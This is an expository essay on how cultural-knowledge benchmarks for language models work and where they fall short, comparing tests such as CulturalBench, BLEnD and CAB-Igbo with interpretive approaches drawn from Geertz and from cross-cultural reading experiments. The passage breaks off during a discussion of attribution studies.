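# Testing how language models interpret across cultures: the limits of cultural-knowledge benchmarks

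## Facts about a culture and readings from within it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to produce a plausible continuation of any text it is given. People in most countries now use chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, but the models do not serve all of them equally well. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, reviewed 90 papers on culture in language models. Almost all of them reported a bias towards Western culture or the English language, or better performance on them.

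Concern about this gap has led researchers to build many tests of how models handle particular cultures. Many ask for facts, such as what a festival marks, what people eat at a wedding, or who greets whom first. Critics object that two people can know the same facts and still interpret a scene, a story or a remark quite differently, and that a test of facts will not show whether a model can understand each interpretation.

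### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and an agreed way of marking the answers. The researcher gives the model each item, compares its replies with an answer key, and reports the model's accuracy, the share of replies that are correct. Because every model gets the same items, researchers can rank models by their scores.

Most items are either multiple choice or open-ended, where the model writes its own answer. A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but a model that guesses randomly among four options will still score about 25%. For open-ended items, a person or another program has to decide whether the answer matches the key. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two prominent cultural benchmarks. BLEnD covers everyday knowledge in 16 cultures, with short-answer questions in several languages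 and multiple-choice questions in English. CulturalBench covers 45 countries and uses only multiple choice.

In *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) give a typical knowledge question, which asks what foods a kosher diet strictly prohibits. The correct answer is the same no matter who is asked. Facts like this, which one person can state and another can check, are called declarative cultural knowledge. A knowledge benchmark asks for such facts and scores the answers against a single key. Among the more than 375 papers in their survey, Chakraborty and colleagues counted over 100 that contributed a dataset on cultural knowledge.

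### Why country and language stand in for culture

Comparing cultures requires defining the groups to compare, but Adilazuarda and colleagues found that none of the 90 papers they surveyed explicitly defined "culture". The papers defined it implicitly through their choice of data. A dataset about festivals in Indonesia, for example, in effect treats Indonesian festivals as the culture under study. Adilazuarda and colleagues call such stand-ins proxies. Some proxies identify the group (region, language, religion, age), and others identify the part of life being tested (food, kinship, etiquette). To identify the group, 37 of the papers used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), a study of nine countries, still describes grouping by country as the norm in the field.

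The reasons are largely practical. International surveys such as the World Values Survey report their results by country, and a recruiting platform can find native Swahili speakers far more easily than members of a particular church. Adilazuarda and colleagues call the usual contrast between one region and "the West" sociologically problematic, but accept it as a useful way to show that models represent non-Western practices poorly.

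Using countries and languages as proxies for culture loses detail. Borders are political, and a label such as "Spanish" covers many ways of speaking and living. Categories borrowed from Western debates about diversity also tend to leave out divisions that matter more elsewhere, such as caste. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, point out that any combination of attributes can define a culture, even dog lovers from Albuquerque, so no list of groups can be complete. In this field's papers, "Japanese readers" usually means the people who answered some questions in Japanese, or from Japan. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends treating such proxies as partial windows, which seems about right.

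### The white lanterns

In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a scene with white lanterns to illustrate what they think knowledge benchmarks miss. In East Asian settings the scene typically suggests mourning, because white lanterns are used in funeral rites there. Viewers from other backgrounds may find it tranquil, or even festive. The example comes from Dai and colleagues' benchmark, CEDAR, which consists entirely of situations to which speakers of different languages attach different emotions.

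The viewer who sees a festival may lack a fact, like a guest who walks into a funeral expecting a party. But a viewer can learn about the funeral custom and still find the picture calm. A subjective interpretation is what a person takes a scene, text or remark to mean, or how they feel about it. Two people's interpretations may differ without either being wrong. The shared associations, expectations and values behind such interpretations form a cultural framework.

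A tester could put at least three questions to a model about the lanterns:

- **Custom.** When do people in East Asia hang white lanterns?
- **Reaction.** What would most viewers in Japan feel on seeing this scene?
- **Reading.** What does this scene convey? Here the person asking has not named a country, but mentioned earlier in the conversation a trip home to Kyoto for the New Year.

A reference book can answer the custom question. The reaction question needs a survey, but once someone has run it, that question also has one answer, which should be the same whether a Kenyan or a Korean asks. Saha and colleagues draw on work in psychology that treats this as a separate ability, defined by how accurately a person estimates the proportion of a group that holds some belief or preference. Someone can know a lot about a society's customs and still estimate badly.

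The reading question has no answer key until somebody decides whose standpoint counts. The model has to notice the hint about Kyoto, judge whether it matters, and offer a reading. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) studies a small everyday version of the problem, whether 6 PM counts as "evening" or "afternoon". Because there was no correct answer to score against, the study measured how far a model's answers for different cultures diverged as the conversation supplied more cultural cues. The answers did diverge, which is evidence that the cues have an effect, but answers can diverge without getting closer to what people in each culture would say.

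A sceptic might reply that the reading question is only the reaction question plus a guess about who is asking. Experiments are needed to determine whether it involves anything more.

### A notation for readings

A little notation helps to keep these cases apart. Let:

- *x* be an item, such as the lantern scene;
- *y* be a possible reading of it, such as "mourning";
- *c* be a group of people, such as native speakers of Japanese;
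- *p_c(y|x)* be the share of group *c* who give reading *y* to item *x*.

If everyone picks exactly one reading from a list, the shares for each group and item add up to 1. Suppose 70% of group A read the lanterns as mourning, 20% as calm and 10% as festive, while in group B the figures are 10%, 50% and 40%. Then *p_A(mourning|x)* = 0.7 and *p_B(mourning|x)* = 0.1.

A group's label distribution is its full set of shares, and its majority label is its most common answer, here "mourning" for A and "calm" for B. The cross-cultural shift is the change in the distribution from one group to the other. Majority labels are convenient but lose information, since a group in which 95% see mourning gets the same label as one in which 55% do. The shares are also estimates. Dai and colleagues asked at least five native speakers about each item, and with five people, one answer changes a share by 0.2.

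A knowledge item has the same key for every group. People's answers may still vary, since many Norwegians will not know when white lanterns go up in Taiwan, but an answer that departs from the key is an error. On an interpretive item, the standard is *p_c* itself, which changes with *c*. Varied answers therefore make an item interpretive only if the test designer also holds that the people who gave them were not mistaken, and for some items that will be open to dispute. An interpretive benchmark is a test made of interpretive items, where the expected answer depends on the reader's standpoint.

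The reaction question falls between a fact about a culture and a reading from within it. It fixes *c* in the wording ("viewers in Japan") and asks for the most common *y*, which turns a distribution of feelings into a fact with one correct answer. The same survey data could therefore be used both to mark answers to a reaction question right or wrong and as the standard for judging a reading.

None of this supports conclusions about individuals. In the invented group A, three viewers in ten do not see mourning, so a model that assumes every member does will misjudge those three. Dai and colleagues similarly warn that their labels are statistical tendencies within a language group, not rules for profiling people.

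### Winks, sheep and trivia

Dai and colleagues argue that existing evaluations mostly test "declarative knowledge" of geography or customs, and so fail to capture the "subjective interpretative variance" between cultures. A sentence or picture with the same content everywhere can still have different emotional effects in different cultures.

The idea long predates language models. In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973) took an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to send a conspiratorial signal to a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both. A third boy may copy the movement to make fun of the winker, and may practise at home in front of a mirror. "Rapidly contracting his right eyelids" is a thin description of what each boy does. A thick description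 explains what each is doing in terms of the shared code that gives a wink its meaning.

Geertz was arguing against the anthropologist Ward Goodenough, who held that a society's culture consists of whatever one has to know or believe to behave acceptably to its members. On that view, an investigator could in principle write the rules down, and a stranger who followed them would pass for a native. Geertz thought this confused knowing how to wink with winking. A knowledge benchmark fits Goodenough's view rather well, because it samples the rules and counts how many the model gets right.

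A story Geertz recorded in Morocco is closer to the lantern example. In 1912 robbers attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen and took his goods. The traditional trade pact entitled him to claim several times their value, so he went with a friendly sheikh into rebel territory, seized the robbers' flock and negotiated damages of 500 sheep. Cohen and both Berber groups regarded this as a settlement. The French authorities knew of the trade pact, since they had prohibited it. But when Cohen came back with his sheep, they did not believe his account, accused him of spying for the rebels, imprisoned him and kept the sheep. Giving the French more facts about the custom would probably not have helped him.

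Geertz was scornful of "turning it into traits and counting it" as a way to study culture. But he saw no reason in principle why a cultural interpretation should be less open to explicit standards of appraisal than a biological observation, and he complained that his own field had hardly any. His objection to counting also applies to some of the newer tests. The quantity *p_c(y|x)* is a count too, and it records that 70% of a group saw mourning without recording why. Adilazuarda and colleagues, who bring Geertz's distinction into this field, say that a thick description must include people's own explanations of what they do. In testing, thin evaluation scores a model against fixed answers out of context, even if the questions are about interpretation. Thick evaluation judges meaning in context with the people concerned.

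Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) make the case from linguistics in *Culture is Not Trivia*. They first reviewed the limitations reported in 57 papers on culture and language technology. About 40% of the papers acknowledged covering only a few cultures, and 12% acknowledged that their data was static while culture changes. Nationality was the proxy for culture in 36%. Zhou and colleagues attribute these recurring problems to the lack of a theory of culture. In the theory they recommend, people continually make and remake culture as they interact, and the social meaning of a way of speaking or dressing depends on who uses it, to whom and when. For example, when Asian American high-school students put on a "foreign speaker" style of English, it can be an accommodation with an immigrant parent or mockery with a classmate. A list of facts about how the students talk would not distinguish these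 two uses.

They also argue that datasets researchers extract from online talk about cultures can only teach a model stereotypes, and that these datasets leave out whatever nobody thinks to remark on. For example, saying "pop" for a fizzy drink may mark a speaker as a Midwesterner. Knowing that Midwesterners say "pop" is different, because it is knowledge of what people believe about Midwesterners, and this is the kind that turns up in online discussion. The argument is persuasive for such datasets but weaker against questions that local people write and check, although local people may also overlook what they take for granted.

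Zhou and colleagues would keep factual tests. For many products they suggest the more modest aim of localization, which means fitting one application to a stated audience. An agent that orders groceries should respect religious dietary laws, and a list of facts may cover most of what it needs. For a health chatbot, they note that it might be more useful to group users by medical literacy than by nationality.

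These critics share a complaint but propose different remedies. Dai and colleagues keep language groups and fixed labels but change the questions. Zhou and colleagues would question the groups as well. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, would judge how well a model supports its reading with evidence, because more than one interpretation can be right. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) also criticizes the multiple-choice format for letting pattern-matching pass for understanding, which would be a fault even in a purely factual test.

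The two sorts of test are not always easy to tell apart. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) sorted 20 benchmarks by how they treat culture and concluded that most prominent ones treat it as a body of facts or a set of attitudes that a survey can collect. But they placed BLEnD among both the tests of factual recall and those that treat culture as something people enact in context.

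The criticism concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named for. A high score on questions about lanterns, kosher food and wedding customs shows that a model can answer such questions. That the model understands the culture is an inference, which evidence could support or weaken. If the models that know the most facts also give readings that follow *p_c* from group to group, then a knowledge benchmark is a cheap and adequate substitute for an interpretive one. A model that can recite the funeral custom and still tells the user from Kyoto that the lanterns look cheerful would support the criticism, particularly if such cases were common. It may also be that *p_c* barely changes between groups for most everyday material, in which case an interpretive benchmark would have little to measure outside a few well-chosen scenes.

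## How cultural-knowledge benchmarks work and where they stop

A knowledge benchmark needs an answer key. An atlas gives the capital of Peru, but no reference book records what preschool children in every country eat as a snack. Test designers therefore ask local people and turn their replies into a key. CulturalBench and BLEnD both put each question to five people, but they handle disagreement among the five differently, which affects what a score means.

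### From a packet of tissues to a score

In Singapore, people reserve a seat by leaving a packet of tissues on it. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses this custom to show how its questions are made. A Singaporean contributor states the custom in one sentence. A chatbot turns it into a question, "What do Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats?", with four options: a tissue packet, a wallet, sunglasses or a book. The contributor corrects the draft, tries it on an AI model and revises it until the model answers wrongly. Chiu and colleagues call the questions human-written, although the chatbot writes the first draft of each question and its wrong options.

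Five people from Singapore then vote on the options. All must be Singaporean nationals who spent most of their childhood there. They may choose more than one option because some questions have several right answers. For example, people in China use both chopsticks and spoons every day. A question stays in the test only if at least one option receives four or more votes. Chiu and colleagues had 2,486 questions at this stage and kept 1,227. The published *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has 1,696.

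The questions come in two formats. CulturalBench-Easy is ordinary multiple choice. In CulturalBench-Hard, the model judges each of the four options separately as true or false, and gets the mark only if all four judgments are correct. Random guessing scores (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%, on the hard version. A program marks each reply by looking for the right label in the first two tokens (word fragments).

In 2024 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 88.8% on the easy version, against 92.4% for people. On the hard version it scored 61.5%, against 92.6% for people. Chiu and colleagues suspect that guessing raises models' scores on the easy version. Some of the drop also comes from the hard version's scoring, which requires a model to judge all four statements in a question correctly. If a model judged each statement correctly 88.6% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all four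 right in 0.886⁴, or about 62%, of cases. On the same assumption, people would need to be right about 98% of the time per statement to reach their score. GPT-4o still trails people, but the gap per statement may be closer to ten percentage points than thirty.

### The same questions in sixteen places

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee et al., 2024) uses the same questions for every country. Contributors from 16 countries and regions proposed questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that could apply to only one country, which left 500 templates such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They then replaced "your country" with each country's name, and native speakers translated the questions.

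Five local people answer each question in their own words, each giving up to three answers. If someone does not know, the researchers look for a replacement. Reviewers from the country delete nonsensical replies, merge variants such as "sleep" and "go to bed", and count how many people gave each answer. These counts are close to a label distribution, although people can give more than one answer and five is a very small sample.

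BLEnD's two formats use these votes differently. In the short-answer format, a program reduces words to their basic forms and accepts a reply that matches any answer the five people gave. In the multiple-choice format, the correct option is the answer with the most votes, and the wrong options are answers from other countries. If three people name biscuits as the usual snack and one names fruit, "fruit" earns full marks as a short answer, but only "biscuits" can be the correct multiple-choice option.

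Myung and colleagues' benchmark has 15,000 short-answer questions in 13 languages and 37,557 multiple-choice questions, all in English. They tested 16 models. On short answers in the local language, the models averaged 79.2% for the United States, 50.8% for Iran, 21.2% for northern Nigeria and 12.2% for Ethiopia. Weak Amharic explains part of the Ethiopian result, since models did better on Ethiopia when the questions were in English. Myung and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring program rejects some correct answers because it doesn't recognize every form of a word. But the countries ranked in much the same order on the multiple-choice questions, where neither problem arises. The correlation between countries' average scores on English short answers and on multiple choice was 0.98.

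### Which tests are near their ceiling

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) draws its questions from local exams in 44 languages. Its successor, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), has over 220,000 questions from school, university, professional and driving exams in 91 languages and 86 countries. For *Global PIQA* (2025), more than 350 researchers wrote everyday common-sense questions in languages they speak, each with one right and one wrong solution. About 60% of the questions in the main set involve local foods, customs or other culturally specific matters. IndQA, described in OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), contains 2,278 questions in 12 languages, written by 261 Indian experts. Models answer in their own words, and another model marks the answers against weighted criteria that the experts wrote for each question.

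The table below gives the best score available for each test. The IndQA figure comes from the technology site Parameter, and the Global PIQA figure from LLM Stats' *Global PIQA* leaderboard.

| Test | Format | Score from guessing | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench-Easy | Four options | 25% | 88.8% (GPT-4o, 2024) |
| CulturalBench-Hard | Four true-or-false judgements | 6.25% | 61.5% (GPT-4o, 2024) |
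| Global PIQA | Two options | 50% | 93.4% (Gemini 3 Pro, 2025) |
| INCLUDE-2.0 | Four options | 25% | 79.7% (Gemini 3.5 Flash, 2026) |
| IndQA | Free answer | About 0% | Below 40% (GPT-5, 2025) |

CulturalBench-Easy was within four points of human performance in 2024, so it has since been of little use for distinguishing strong models. Global PIQA is also close to its ceiling on average, though its two-option questions inflate scores. A model that knew 80% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 90%. The average also hides poor performance in some languages. On a second set of 103 Global PIQA questions, translated into 131 language varieties, the best commercial model scored 68 percentage points lower in its worst language than in its best.

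INCLUDE-2.0 leaves models more room to improve, especially on local knowledge. Romanou and colleagues separate well-documented facts about a place, such as major historical events, from facts that mainly local sources record, such as folk practices and home cooking. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 86.4% on the well-documented facts and 75.2% on the local ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 83.3% and 67.0%. The average drop across the four commercial models was 14.5 points. The boundary between the categories is rough, because GPT-5.5 sorted the facts and people agreed with it only 76% of the time. Newer models may also have narrowed the gap.

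For IndQA, OpenAI kept only questions that most of its own strongest models had failed, so a low score at launch was close to guaranteed. The low score does not mean that GPT-5 knew less than 40% of what an educated Indian knows. OpenAI warns that the selection may put its models at a disadvantage against other companies' models and that scores in different Indian languages are not comparable.

### The case for factual tests

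Cultural-knowledge benchmarks cover more of the world than any other kind of cultural test. A factual question needs one author and a few people to check it, which is how Global PIQA reached 141 language varieties and INCLUDE-2.0 reached 32 African languages. A test of interpretation needs enough people from every group to estimate how the group's interpretations of each item vary. For most of these languages, nobody has assembled such a panel.

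Factual answers can also be corrected. If the answer key gives the wrong voting age for Bolivia, a Bolivian can point to the law. Because the key doesn't change, researchers can run the same questions on each new model. On CulturalBench-Hard, for example, the score of Anthropic's mid-range model rose from 34.5% to 51.5% between March and June 2024.

These tests have also found failures that anyone can recognize without a theory of interpretation. People who examined GPT-4's wrong answers on BLEnD found that it had invented a famous Azerbaijani basketball player and had answered many food questions about West Java with a single well-known dish, seblak. About 18% of the answers they examined on North Korea used words that only South Koreans use.

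Results can also challenge the plausible assumption that a Chinese company's model knows most about China. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 scored highest of all the models on BLEnD's questions about China, but a later Qwen model scored 50.7% on CulturalBench's East Asia questions, compared with GPT-4o's 61.4%. The two tests use different questions, and their results are specific enough for someone to investigate why they disagree.

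The strongest argument for cultural-knowledge benchmarks may be that interpretation often requires knowledge. A model that has never encountered white lanterns in descriptions of funerals has no basis for interpreting them as a sign of mourning. This would make a low score on questions about a culture good evidence that a model will misinterpret people from that culture, even if a high score is only weak evidence that it will understand them.

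### What happens to disagreement

In BLEnD, the most popular answer to a question received an average of 3.16 votes out of five. So on average, nearly two people in five did not give the answer marked correct in the multiple-choice version, even though the researchers dropped questions from that version when no answer had more than one vote. Some of the variation will reflect region, age or class, and some will be accidental, because many foods are common snacks and people name whichever comes to mind.

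Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, blame the wording of the questions. For example, one BLEnD question asks what young people in Spain usually drink at a nightclub. Any answer is a generalization with exceptions, and people who know the country equally well will generalize differently. Branco and colleagues argue that such questions also push people towards stereotypes and whatever outsiders find picturesque.

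CulturalBench avoids the problem by discarding any question on which no option gets four votes, which removed about half of the 2,486 candidates. Many of those were probably poor questions, and others were too local. A panel from England may know nothing of a Welsh custom, so Chiu and colleagues sent some rejected questions to people in Wales. But the rule also removes good questions on which people in a country such as Peru disagree. The rule partly explains the high human score, since the test contains only questions on which local people had already agreed.

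In their review of 20 benchmarks, AlKhamissi and colleagues list six recurring faults. Designers recruit from online platforms whose users are disproportionately Western and urban, treat countries as cultures, let a few annotators stand for a whole group, reduce moral judgement to survey scales, assume consensus, and remove context. They report that almost all the benchmarks recruit from such platforms and most rely on a few annotators to represent a group. They mark only about a third as treating countries as cultures, and a similar share as assuming consensus. Their table doesn't mark CulturalBench for either of these last two faults, which is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's grouping by country and its four-vote rule, so the list of faults seems more useful than the verdicts on individual tests.

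Knowledge benchmarks that allow several correct answers can show a little about how models handle variation within a country. On the 86 CulturalBench questions with more than one correct answer, models averaged 25.2% in the hard format, compared with 43.4% on the rest, while people did almost equally well on both. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models tend to settle on a single answer.

### Picking the right option without knowing why

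Chiu and colleagues tried answering CulturalBench-Easy without looking at the questions. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with related meanings, and chose the option whose embedding was most similar to that of the country's name. This got 40.4% of the questions right. The method uses no knowledge of customs, only associations between a country's name, such as "Bangladesh", and certain words. BLEnD's multiple-choice questions might be answerable in the same way, since their wrong options come from other countries.

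The CAB-Igbo benchmark tests the format more directly. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* describes 296 questions about the proverbs, funerals, kinship, food and other customs of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria. The questions come from Igbo community sources. Each appears once with four options and once without, and in the second version the model must explain the answer in two to four sentences. A native-speaking linguist scored the explanations for 59 of the questions, which the researchers put to eight models in English, Igbo and a mixture of the two.

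On those 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model in the study, scored 97.2% and 26.0%. No other model gave fully correct explanations more than 4.5% of the time. Shuffling the options significantly lowered the accuracy of four of the eight models.

One proverb shows how a model might manage this. It teaches that people share resources first through the extended family and then through the nuclear family. In one wrong option, people must divide resources into strictly equal individual portions, disregarding family hierarchies, to promote "absolute egalitarianism". A reader with no knowledge of Igbo culture would probably reject that as the meaning of a traditional African proverb. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 99.0% on the full set of multiple-choice questions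 in English, which also suggests the wrong options were too easy to spot. It scored 46.1% in Igbo, so the format still exposes a model that cannot read the language well.

The drop from 87.0% to 2.3% probably overstates how much the answer options help. Explaining a custom is harder than naming it, and "fully correct" is a strict standard. There was also only one human judge, whose separate scores for accuracy and cultural richness were identical for every response, so it is doubtful that they measured different things. A fairer comparison would require only a short answer, or would also give the multiple-choice test to people who know nothing about the Igbo. Even so, the gap is so large that it would be unwise to treat the multiple-choice scores as a measure of understanding.

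### Customs without an occasion

AlKhamissi and colleagues write that benchmarks treat culture as facts, survey attitudes, bias or dynamics. Bias appears as stereotypes in a model's output. Dynamics is their term for culture as something people perform and improvise for a particular audience on a particular occasion. They classify CulturalBench as a test of facts.

The question about seats in Singapore shows how a factual item leaves out interpretation. The wording already tells the model that people are reserving seats, so the model only has to name the object they use. But someone carrying a tray through a crowded food court sees a packet of tissues on an empty chair and has to work out whether somebody left it to reserve the seat or forgot it.

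Naming the country in a question also reveals which culture the answer should come from. Branco and colleagues point out that people talking to a chatbot rarely begin with "in Portugal". They had Portuguese students write questions that sound natural in Portugal but do not name it, such as what year the republican revolution took place. Portugal became a republic in 1910 and Brazil in 1889, so the right answer depends on where the person asking lives. The resulting test, Tuguesice-PT, has 327 questions. For comparison, they made a Portuguese version of BLEnD with 232. They ran each test twice, once with the questions alone and once with an instruction to assume a Portuguese cultural context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

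| Model | Tuguesice-PT, question alone | Tuguesice-PT, with instruction | BLEnD-PT, question alone | BLEnD-PT, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 57.2 | 44.0 | 47.0 |

The instruction made almost no difference on BLEnD-PT, whose questions already name Portugal. On Tuguesice-PT, it raised Gemini's score by 42 points. Gemini could evidently answer many of the questions but did not treat them as coming from Portugal by default. It is debatable whether this is a fault, since most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil and a short question may contain no word that shows which country is meant.

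Gervásio is a version of Llama with further training on Portuguese. With the question alone, it beat Llama by 14 points, which Branco and colleagues take as evidence that their test identifies models specialized in the culture. But with the instruction, Llama scored slightly higher. The extra training seems to have changed which country the model assumes by default more than what it knows about Portugal. Showing this required testing the models both with and without the country named, because the results without it would have looked like a difference in knowledge.

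### What better questions could repair

Several of these faults come from how the benchmarks were built and could be fixed. BLEnD includes a question about the main dish at Thanksgiving in northern Nigeria, where nobody celebrates the holiday. The question is there because the designers wanted the same template for every country, and a local editor could remove it. Myung and colleagues removed such questions from the multiple-choice version whenever people in any country had marked them as inapplicable.

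Designers can also make answers harder to guess by choosing more plausible wrong options or by asking for open-ended answers, as IndQA does, but open-ended answers are harder to grade. CAB-Igbo also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. It agreed closely with the linguist on the quality of the language but hardly at all on cultural accuracy, which it scored too generously.

Questions can also include an occasion. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) puts cultural facts into 2,610 everyday scenarios from 51 regions and leaves out explicit hints about the culture. One example requires the model to recognize a late-August festival from a question in Chinese, recall what different flowers symbolize and recommend some. The best setup, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, scored 44.5%, compared with 37.9% without search. Search helped, but less than one might expect if missing facts were the only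 difficulty. The score is low partly by design, because the researchers made many easy questions harder and dropped those that every setup answered correctly. The method also works for the tissue packet, since a question could describe the food court and ask whether the chair is free.

Benchmarks could even account for some of the variation within a country. BLEnD already includes vote counts, and a larger panel would make them more reliable. A designer could then ask the model what share of people in a country would give each answer, and score it on how close it came. This would still test factual knowledge, like the question about how most viewers in Japan would react to the lanterns.

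### Two readers, one key

Even with these repairs, an item cannot record that two readers differ and neither is wrong. The wording of a BLEnD question about Korea, for example, fixes the group *c* as Koreans, and the marking does not depend on the reader's own standpoint.

INCLUDE-2.0 (Romanou and colleagues) comes closest to an exception, with a category for questions whose answer changes with the region. Most of these questions concern rules, such as speed limits, but the category also covers historical interpretations and disputed events, where national curricula may accept different answers. The answer key can therefore differ between countries, but each country still has only one answer per question, the one an examiner would accept. A pupil who gives that answer shows that they know the official interpretation, whether or not they agree with it.

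CAB-Igbo ran into the same limit when it asked models to answer as people from two Igbo states, Imo and Ebonyi. Accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points. The paper first interprets this as a sign that models attach no meaning to the two names, but also notes that multiple choice may be the wrong tool for detecting a difference. Every question had the same correct option for both states, so a model with a detailed understanding of how they differ would have produced the same result.

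Efforts to improve factual questions tend to make this limit stricter. Branco and colleagues require every question in Tuguesice-PT to be factual, to have only one possible answer, and to be answerable by anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal. They rule out, for example, asking who is right in the debate over legalizing abortion. Lin and colleagues likewise ask for objective answers. Such rules make marking dependable, but they exclude any question on which two well-informed Portuguese people could reasonably disagree.

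## How culture changes people's reading of the same event

Geertz's story of Cohen and his sheep is an example of groups reading the same events differently, but one story isn't enough to tell how common or how large such differences are. Psychologists have run experiments on the question for about a century. Some of the best-known results have held up better than others, and nearly all are differences between averages, with a lot of overlap between the groups.

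### Filling in what a story leaves out

A schema is a set of expectations about a kind of event, such as a wedding or a visit to the doctor. People build schemas from experience and use them to fill in what a text leaves out. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett made the idea well known in *Remembering* (1932). He gave English readers "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale, and asked them to write it out from memory several times, at increasing intervals. Their versions became shorter and more like an ordinary English story, with canoes turning into boats, for example.

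For more than sixty years nobody managed to replicate this. In *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* (1999), Bergman and Roediger followed Bartlett's procedure closely and succeeded. They tested people 15 minutes after reading, a week later, and, if they could still reach them, six months later. People forgot much of the story, and the proportion of distorted material in their accounts grew with the delay. However, *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) points out that Bartlett himself also recorded some impressively accurate recall.

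Bartlett had no Native American readers to compare with his English ones, so the tale may be hard for anyone to remember. Margaret Steffensen, Chitra Joag-Dev and Richard Anderson addressed this problem in 1979 by using two texts and two groups. *Register, Cohesion, and Cross-Cultural Reading Comprehension* (Steffensen, 1981) describes the design. Adults from India and the United States read two letters, one about an Indian wedding and one about an American wedding. After each letter, they did an unrelated task to clear their short-term memory, then wrote the letter down as exactly as they could.

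Each group read the letter about its own kind of wedding faster and recalled more of it. Readers also added details that fitted the custom but weren't in that letter. They made more errors that seriously changed the meaning with the other letter. Each letter was easier for a different group, so the difficulty of the texts can't explain the result. Steffensen reports the same pattern among American and Australian Aboriginal women who listened to stories about illness and treatment.

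In *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension* (1981), Reynolds, Taylor and colleagues looked for the effect within one country. American eighth-grade pupils read a letter in which a boy describes his school day. While he queues for lunch, another pupil tells him he is so ugly that the doctor who delivered him slapped his face. The boy insults him back, everyone laughs, more people join in, and a teacher comes over to quiet them. The scene shows "sounding", a game of ritual insults played mainly by Black boys. The researchers expected Black pupils to recognize the game and white pupils to see a fight.

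The researchers first tested a version of the letter on 186 pupils and found only a weak effect, because many Black pupils also thought it described a fight. Interviews suggested that the scene looked like a real confrontation because one boy accidentally bumped into another and the first insult contained a racial slur. They rewrote the letter and analysed the answers of 96 other pupils. This time, 43% of white pupils thought the onlookers laughed because there was a fight, compared with 15% of Black pupils.

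The pupils also rated statements about the scene, some of which fitted a fight and some a game. The groups rated the two kinds of statement differently, and the published statistics imply that this difference accounted for about 6% of the variation in the first experiment and 37% in the second. These percentages are values of partial eta squared, a common measure of effect size that gives the share of variation an effect accounts for once the other effects in the analysis are set aside. The rewording was probably not the only cause of the larger effect, since the schools also changed. The second experiment compared a school in Memphis with two in rural Illinois.

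Reynolds and colleagues note that one could say the white children misinterpreted the text. If so, the letter tests knowledge of a custom, and a sentence explaining the game would probably bring the two groups' readings closer together. The same is largely true of the wedding letters. These experiments show that missing knowledge changes what people take a text to mean, which supports factual tests at least as much as it supports the critics of those tests.

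Steffensen gives an example that is closer to the critics' point. She writes that British readers of Kingsley Amis's *Lucky Jim* see a story about class conflict, while American readers see a clumsy young academic trying to secure a permanent job. Many of those Americans know a good deal about the British class system, but they think first of the struggle for tenure, which fits the text well enough. She offers this as an observation and did not test any readers.

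### Explaining why someone did it

People can explain what someone did by pointing to the person's character or to the circumstances. In many Western experiments, people gave character too much weight, a tendency psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. Morris and Peng (1994), in *Culture and Cause*, argued that this error reflects a theory of behaviour more widespread in individualist cultures than in collectivist ones. In their first study, American and Chinese students differed in how they saw the causes of social events but not of physical ones. For instance, when shown a fish swimming near a group of fish, Chinese high-school students were more likely than American ones to think that outside forces drove its movements.

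Morris and Peng then studied two real murder cases in the United States. In one, a Chinese physics graduate shot his supervisor, and in the other, an American postal worker shot his boss. English-language newspapers tended to explain the crimes by the killers' personal traits, while Chinese-language newspapers tended to explain them by the killers' situations. When American and Chinese graduate students rated a list of possible causes, their answers differed in the same way. The finding became widely known, and *Cultural Variations in Cognition* lists China among the places where the error "fails to occur".

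Lien and colleagues (2006), psychologists in Taiwan, thought this went too far. In *華人沒有基本與終極歸因偏誤嗎？* (roughly, "Are the Chinese free of the fundamental and ultimate attribution errors?"), they noted that the Chinese students in the original survey were all living in the United States. Newcomers with few resources may notice the pressures of a situation more, whatever their culture. The two cases also differed in ways unrelated to nationality. For example, the postal worker's colleagues also had grievances against management, which makes his circumstances look more important.

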